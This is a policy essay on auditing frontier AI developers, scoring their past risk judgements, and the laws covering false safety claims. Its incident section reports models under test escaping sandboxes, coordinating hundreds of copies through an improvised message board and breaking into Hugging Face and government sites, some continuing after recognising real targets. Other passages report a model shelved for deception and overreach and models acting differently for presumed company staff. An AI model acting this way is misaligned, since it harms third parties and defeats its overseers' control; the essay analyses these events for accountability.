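A central fund would not help with METR's main weakness, which is that it needs the developer's permission for access. In Gujarat, the law required plants to submit to audits. The regulator also had a pollution limit and an accepted way of measuring against it, while evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. With so few frontier developers and qualified evaluators, random assignment would often send the same team back to the same developer. The effect sizes therefore don't transfer to AI, though AI evaluators are probably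 susceptible to the pressures that affected Gujarat's auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes replacing the loose word "audited" with four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors can be more confident in their conclusions at each higher level.

At level 1, which gives "limited" assurance, auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They can query several versions of the model through the developer's interface and see some unpublished information about the system and the decisions around it. Level 2 gives "moderate" assurance and takes months. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals and can switch off its safeguards. They can also examine training logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety cases and past incidents, and they interview staff and review how the company makes decisions. The upper levels move towards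 continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

Apollo's three days with Astra would fall short of level 1. METR's autumn work at Anthropic was closer to level 2, judging by the data it received. A level 1 audit could show a government buyer that a particular version of a model passed certain tests, but it would probably take level 2 access to find out whether executives had seen a failed test before they approved the release.

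A level describes how hard the auditors looked, but a buyer also needs to know what they were looking for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific claims by the developer. Apollo's work at OpenAI, for instance, covers the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would refute.

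### Objections to auditing

Cost is a weak objection to private audits of the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, less than 1% of its $30 billion annualised revenue as of April. A small company selling a narrow tool to one agency could not afford anything similar, which is a reason to match the level of audit to the danger.

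Secrecy is a better objection, because an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the developer's premises with its equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does.

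Redactions are harder to settle. Some details would help attackers, so Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, went too far when he told Krywko that a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". But Anthropic said it made its October redactions because of competition with other developers, and a government customer is not a competitor. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive Transluce's full findings. An agency could make access to the unredacted report a condition of buying the model.

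There are also too few qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public believes about two of the Pentagon's suppliers. The new money should eventually lead to more trained evaluators, but models improve faster than people gain the experience needed to evaluate them.

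The most troubling possibility is that audits make people confident in unsafe models. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She writes that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Models may also behave differently for auditors. Transluce found that models were slightly more cautious when they inferred that they were talking to an AI company's employee. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

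Cotra is right about claims that a model would never turn against its developer. Her argument applies much less to claims that a company switched on a filter, kept its logs or told a customer that it had changed the model. Auditors can check those claims against records, as they routinely do in other industries. A government could require such audits now and treat judgments about alignment as expert opinion.

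### Who can examine a classified deployment

METR's and Apollo's published lists of assessments include no model running on a classified government network. Someone may still have audited one, since the audit might be secret too.

Access to classified information requires both a security clearance and a "need to know", and the agency that holds the information usually decides who needs to know. A private evaluator would therefore need permission from the customer as well as the developer. Large contractors have cleared staff who could do the work, but many of these contractors also sell to the agencies whose systems they would examine.

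Public bodies are the better candidates. In the United States, congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies can demand classified briefings, although few of their staff could test a model themselves. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has cleared investigators, but it can't compel access to some records of foreign intelligence work. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine the department's own systems, but the defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security and must then explain the decision to Congress. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers also allow tests on classified systems.

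Any of these bodies would find the job easier if the contract stated what counted as failure. Apollo Research recommends that the Pentagon write acceptable failure rates into its prototype agreements, including for tests of whether a model covertly works against its users. A cleared inspector could then tell Congress, without revealing the tasks or the mission, whether the model had stayed within those rates.

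## Comparing earlier judgements with what happened

Developers have been publishing judgements about the dangers of their models since at least 2019, so some can now be compared with later events. A fair comparison has to consider what the developer knew at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether a warning or an assurance was reasonable.

### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the second-smallest version in May, the next in August and the full model in November.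 One reason it gave for releasing the two largest was that it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's warning that GPT-2 could be misused was probably a false alarm. Everyone could download the full model within nine months of the warning, and the harm OpenAI had described did not follow on any scale that people noticed. Fake articles and automated spam did become common some years later, but people made them with much better models. In OpenAI's defence, it had said only that misuse was possible. It would also have struggled to detect misuse, because people can run a downloaded model without the developer seeing what they do with it.

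### Biological weapons and a risk nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological weapons and against theft of its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the previous model had not required these protections, but that the company had begun preparing them early because it expected that a coming model might. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the fear in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He worried that a novice like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, might use the model to make a far more destructive weapon. Kaplan was not certain that Opus 4 was risky, but said it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

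Critics sometimes put it more strongly than Kaplan did. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said evaluators had found that the model "may be able to assist novices". Kaplan's wording is the fairer one to judge the company by.

OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. The company applied the safeguards for its High level in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

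The best public test of these fears was already under way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

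Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models may have helped with some of the work, such as growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

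The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate effect is therefore still plausible, though a very large one is unlikely.

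The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. This probably didn't distort the result, because the researchers registered their main measure before they started and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI.

Both companies had said that they could not rule out their models giving a dangerous amount of help. That was true in May 2025, since the trial had not begun, and it is arguably still true of those models, given how much the trial could have missed. The result does count against a stronger claim, which neither company had made, that the models of mid-2025 could teach a novice to do a virologist's work in a summer.

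A precaution can also be right even if the danger is improbable. Suppose an attack would cost society 10,000 times as much as the protections that would prevent it. The protections would then be worth having if the chance of an attack was more than one in 10,000. No trial of 153 people could show that the chance was lower. The participants also differed from the people Anthropic worried about. They worked four hours a day for eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker might do better, but would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied to the participants.

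The age of the models matters too. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The results came out six months after the trial ended, and by September 2026 Anthropic had judged that its newest model did reach the lower of its two weapons thresholds. The trial provides little evidence about that model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

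Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, has been tested even less. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below it. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, about the earlier Mythos 5, argued that a single final threshold biases a developer towards concluding "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would help. This argument has some force, because proof that a model can do the work of a rare expert may come only after someone has used it that way. But Anthropic had put protections in place for both thresholds anyway, so with Mythos 5 the suspected bias affected the published finding more than the safeguards.

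### Models that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into parts of its research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

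OpenAI had tested the sealed environment and assumed it would hold, but the models found flaws in it that nobody had known about. OpenAI used programs to monitor models' reasoning for signs of trouble in much of its other work, but had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then with the benefit of hindsight, which makes this claim less reassuring.

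People at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs. In late May one team noticed some forbidden internet access and a model using an improvised message board. In early July the models' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service. But the people leading that response did not understand what the message board meant, and the tests resumed.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the cause, and the company took public responsibility on 21 July. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research then investigated what the models had done and found that about 700 separately running copies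 had joined the attack. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover why nobody had acted on the signs in May.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic believed the tests had no internet access and told the models so, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. Neither company had checked properly or was watching the logs as the tests ran. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed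 to reach the third.

Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That seems fair for most of each run, since a model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat what it finds as part of the exercise. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, but carried on. An unreleased newer model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic rightly warned against concluding much from three incidents.

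More cases emerged over the following weeks, several involving governments. On 3 August AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test that began on 25 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that AISI had counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's models had broken into a government health-data portal in June. The models did not reach anyone's medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, reported that officials learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

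The same week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but said the models had seen only public information. In a separate investigation, Transluce found that models apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The department found no sign of damage.

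Outsiders found or announced several of these incidents before the developer did. The developers deserve credit for publishing long accounts afterwards. Anthropic also deserves credit for looking for incidents when nobody had accused it of anything, but it looked only because of a competitor's failure, and its incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Other developers may have had similar failures that nobody has found.

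Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept obtain the Pentagon contracts, complained that technology that had hacked websites on its own was now informing the department's decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a partial answer. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

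These answers are less useful to a government that has bought a version with some of the safeguards removed, such as Claude Gov. A classified network should give a model no route to the internet, which would limit the damage. However, both developers had believed that their tests gave the model no such route either, so an agency should check the isolation for itself and keep checking it while the model runs.

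### Judgements that cost the developer something

OpenAI's warning in August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra came with delays to its own work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

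The warning held up. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI assigned the rating itself, but AISI's later tests support it.

OpenAI gave up more with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that a model does without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked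 without checking back.

OpenAI's judgement that the model was deceptive looks sincere. The company confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so publicity probably wasn't the aim. But not selling the model had a limited cost, since OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. After a summer of break-ins, it also had commercial reasons not to sell a model that exceeded its instructions. Outsiders can't check whether the model was as deceptive as OpenAI thought, because they have never been able to use it.

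The decision also shows the risk to buyers of relying on an earlier version's results. GPT-6 Astra very rarely falsified data in Apollo Research's tests. OpenAI's tests of the next version, 6.1, were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but by OpenAI's account, a buyer who assumed that 6.1 would behave as well as 6 would have been badly wrong.

### A record too short to score

| Claim | Evidence then | Outcome | Verdict |
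|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's larger versions might be misused (OpenAI, 2019) | The quality of the model's writing | OpenAI released every version and found little misuse | Probably a false alarm |
| New models might help a novice make a biological weapon (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025) | Tests that could not rule it out | A small trial found no significant effect on completing the core tasks | Undecided, but a reasonable precaution |
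| Models under test could not reach the internet (OpenAI, 2026) | Tests of the sealed environment | The models got out and broke into Hugging Face | Wrong |
| Models under test could not reach the internet (Anthropic, 2026) | An understanding with Irregular that neither company had checked | Models broke into three organisations | Wrong |
| Astra might have Critical hacking abilities (OpenAI, August 2026) | Internal results a few days old | OpenAI rated it Critical; AISI's tests point the same way | Borne out |
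| GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough to release (OpenAI, September 2026) | Tests showing deception and overreach | OpenAI never released it | Unknown |
| Mythos 5.2 is below the higher weapons threshold (Anthropic, November 2026) | Anthropic's own assessment | None yet | Undecided |

This table has too few cases to give a reliable score. Of the four judgements with a clear or probable verdict, one was right, or 25%. Even if those four were a random sample of all such judgements, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to about 81%. Once the three open cases are decided, the score could be anywhere from one in seven to four in seven.

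The known cases aren't a random sample. Break-ins make news, but few people hear about a test environment that stayed sealed or a "below the threshold" finding that nobody challenged. A falsely reassuring judgement also comes to light only if something goes wrong and someone traces it to the model.

The score also depends on what counts as one judgement. The table counts Anthropic's belief that its tests had no internet access as one mistake. If it counted each test run instead, the company would look almost perfect, because only 6 of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in. The judgements are also about different things, and a developer that is good at measuring hacking skill may be poor at sealing off a network. One average for both would mislead an agency that cares mainly about one of them.

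### When a warning hides whether it was right

A warning often leads people to take precautions, and if the precautions work, the harm doesn't happen. It also wouldn't happen if there had been no danger.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would lead to two attacks a year on average without protections, and the protections stop 95% of attacks. With protections, a dangerous model would have about a 90% chance of a year without an attack, and a harmless model would have a 100% chance. After a year without an attack, the official should therefore still think there is a 47% chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer had released the model without protections, a dangerous model would have had only about a 14% chance of a year without an attack, so the official's estimate could fall to 12% after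 such a year.

The lack of any known biological attack with Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right to worry, because protections were in place. GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually dropped its precaution. Nobody should drop the protections against biological weapons just to find out whether they were necessary, but researchers can switch them off inside a controlled trial, as Hong and colleagues did with the classifiers. A trial several times larger, repeated with each generation of models, would be expensive but could settle much more than the first one did.

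A less controlled test of the warnings about hacking has already begun. The warnings about Mythos Preview helped to justify restricting who could use it, but by December 2026 anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as its successor, Mythos 5. If serious attacks with such models remain rare, the warnings will look exaggerated, but attacks may be rare partly because people spent the intervening months repairing the flaws that Mythos had found.

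## Finding out what follows if a claim is false

OpenAI believed that the test environment its models escaped from in July 2026 was sealed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The department's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

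Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that Attorney General Bonta accused OpenAI of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is an old legal claim against people who unreasonably endanger or obstruct the public, and it doesn't depend on anything the defendant said. Deception is usually harder to prove, and a developer that is merely wrong about its model has often broken no law. Bonta would have to identify a statement and show that it was false or misleading, and under some laws he would also have to show what OpenAI knew when it made the statement.

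### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most direct American rule against false safety claims. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can include this summary in a system card.

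A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. Anthropic believed that its hacking tests had no internet access, but it had never properly checked. If it had publicly said so, a court might well have found the statement unreasonable.

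That assurance would also have had to concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a model reads intelligence reports accurately would normally fall outside the rule. So would many false claims about jailbreaks, because a criminal who uses a model to write ransomware is overseeing it.

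Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In April, Anthropic was taking in that much about every 18 minutes. The company would probably worry more about a lawsuit exposing its internal test records than about the fine.

A bill analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers loosened the draft law by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception and narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

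One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the false-statement rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay entirely silent, because they have to publish their assessments. But the objection has some merit for voluntary statements, such as OpenAI's early warning about Astra. Buyers would be worse off without such statements.

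SB 53 has no general exemption for models sold to armed forces, but it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Otherwise, supplying a model to an outside customer counts as deploying it, so a substantially modified government version would seem to need its own published report, with redactions for national security. But the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, using a process described in its own framework, and a confidentiality term in a Pentagon contract could override the duty to publish.

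New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version, which closely tracks California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a transparency report and a ban on misleading statements similar to California's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that, as in California, large developers have a defence if a statement about their framework was reasonable and made in good faith.

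The amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state attorney general enforces the Act, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers. Private citizens can't sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York can regulate what a developer publishes, but the US Constitution prevents states from regulating how federal forces use a model. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

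### One model, civilian and military customers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, but most of the safety evidence goes to the Commission, and the Act requires little of it to be public.

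A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries of these only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

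The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, far more than the American state penalties. These fines apply to what a developer tells the Commission, but not to everything it tells a customer.

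The Act excludes AI systems that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a developer sells the same system to hospitals and an army, the system must comply with the Act, although the army's own use is exempt. A separate system built only for the army is excluded. If someone later uses that system for policing or disaster relief, the exclusion no longer applies, and they must make sure the system complies.

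The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool, but frontier developers' main duties concern the general-purpose *model* underneath. A developer can't escape its duties for a model on the European market by adding a defence customer. The Act doesn't spell out how the exclusion applies to a version that the developer has trained further and supplies only to an army, and a developer could argue that the whole product is outside the Act.

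### Laws that apply to any seller

Older laws on consumers, investors and government contracts apply to AI developers too. They cover more kinds of claim than SB 53 does, but each protects a particular group of people.

| US law | Who can bring a case | What they have to show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them; intent doesn't matter | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
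| Securities Act, section 11 | Investors who bought shares from the offering | The registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission; the company's intent doesn't matter | Their losses, counted from no more than the offer price |
| Securities Exchange Act, Rule 10b-5 | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission | An important falsehood, told knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that they relied on it and that it caused their loss | Damages for investors, or fines |
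| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a private person on the government's behalf | The seller knowingly or recklessly used a falsehood to get paid, and it was important to the decision to pay | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |

The FTC is already investigating AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not shown that any of these companies deceived anyone.

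The FTC has a large advantage over other claimants because it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertised a 99.9% block rate without adequate tests could face FTC action even if nobody could show the true rate. The agency is less useful to a defence ministry because its job is to protect consumers. It could act on a claim in a public system card much more easily than on one in a classified sales briefing.

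Anthropic's initial public offering in November gave investors new grounds to sue it. Its registration statement had to disclose the important risks to the business, which would include losing government work. The company had told a court that the Pentagon's blacklisting could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, so it could hardly have left the dispute out. Anthropic also can't rely on the usual legal protection for forecasts, which doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering.

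Even so, investors can recover nothing under section 11 while the shares are worth more than the offer price, as Fortune reported they were in early December. A false safety claim might come to light only after a serious accident, when the share price falls. Section 11 would then compensate the shareholders for the fall, but not the people hurt in the accident or the agency that bought the model.

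The False Claims Act is the strongest of these laws for the US government as a buyer, and it has no exemption for defence. The hardest part may be showing that the falsehood was important. Courts look at what the government did once it knew the truth, and if it kept paying, the seller can argue that the claim never mattered. The Pentagon may struggle to persuade a judge that it would have refused to pay for weaker safeguards, because it asked for "minimal refusal rates" and its secretary wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

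### Why hedged claims are hard to prove false

Suppose a developer writes, "We believe our safeguards would stop a novice from making a weapon," and a novice then makes one. The belief was wrong, but the developer may still have held it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion doesn't become unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still win if the company didn't hold the opinion, if the sentence contained a false statement of fact, or if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis.

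The last of these gives a claimant the best chance. If a company wrote that it believed its safeguards were strong but left out that testers had broken them in two days, a reader would wrongly assume that the tests supported the belief. Anthropic was candid in printing AISI's warning that it had little time with Fable 5, and doing so also gave the company good legal protection.

"We cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" is even safer for a developer to say, because it contains no prediction. It is easiest to challenge when it understates what the developer knows. If tests had already shown that a model could build complete attacks by itself, "cannot rule out" would be literally true but misleading. To prove that, a claimant would need the test results and their dates. An official can subpoena these, but a private claimant can usually demand them only after a judge has let the case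 proceed. An employee is often the first person who can point to them.

### Protection for employees who report a false claim

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

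Those protections don't cover talking to journalists, and lawmakers removed contractors from them before the bill passed. A salesperson who heard a colleague mislead a customer would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Federal law offers employees more when the customer is the US government. Under the False Claims Act, an employee can sue on the government's behalf and normally keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered, though the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss the case even if the employee objects. The Act also bars the employer from retaliating. A separate law protects defence contractors' staff who report illegality or serious dangers to recipients such as Congress or an inspector general, but it excludes much of the work done for intelligence agencies.

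None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to someone without a clearance. An engineer who saw a model misbehave on a classified network would have to take the evidence to the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and couldn't send it to Bonta. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they mostly exclude reports about defence procurement.

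### Three bills in Congress

The June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models created no penalty for a false claim, and no federal statute specifically covers safety claims about AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three proposals that could change this. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

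| Proposal | Who would test the models | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model |
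| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is a discussion draft, and its sponsors asked for comments when they published their outline in November. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and said the aim was that safety "never depends on a company’s promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

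Government use gets much less attention. An earlier version of FRONTIER, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a rule on military use in any of the three current proposals. SAFE would have evaluators test models before any internal or external deployment, which could include a version for a classified network if Congress defined deployment broadly enough. Its liability rule would make developers pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would have helped Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't help an agency that relied on a false claim when it bought a model.

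The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require a yearly audit of whether each large developer follows its safety framework. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, although neither could have a financial interest in the other. Letting companies choose and pay their auditors worked badly for Gujarat's pollution audits, so Congress would do better to have the regulator assign the auditors.

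### An invented sale to a defence ministry

Imagine that a large Californian developer sells the defence ministry of an EU country a special version of its model for analysing intelligence. In a private letter, the sales director writes that outside experts spent six weeks trying to get this version to help make a biological weapon, and all failed. But one team had succeeded on the second day, and the director had read its report. A year later, an employee tells the ministry what happened.

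The ministry probably can't use the EU AI Act, because the developer supplied this version only for defence. It could if the developer had also given the Commission the false result as evidence about the model it sells to European businesses.

California's law might cover the letter, although no court has yet decided whether a private sales letter counts. The law's rule against false statements isn't limited to public statements or American customers, and the exceptions for federal activity and federal contracts don't apply to a foreign ministry. The letter concerns a biological weapon, so it is plausibly about catastrophic risk, and the director can't claim good faith. Even if Bonta won, the penalty for the letter would be at most $1 million, and the ministry would receive none of it.

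The FTC would have little reason to act unless the developer had told ordinary customers the same thing. Shareholders could sue only if the false claim had also reached investors, and any damages would go to the shareholders. The False Claims Act doesn't apply because the US government didn't pay for the model. If the Pentagon had bought it, the Act would have been available, but the Pentagon would have had to show that the six-week test mattered to its decision to pay.

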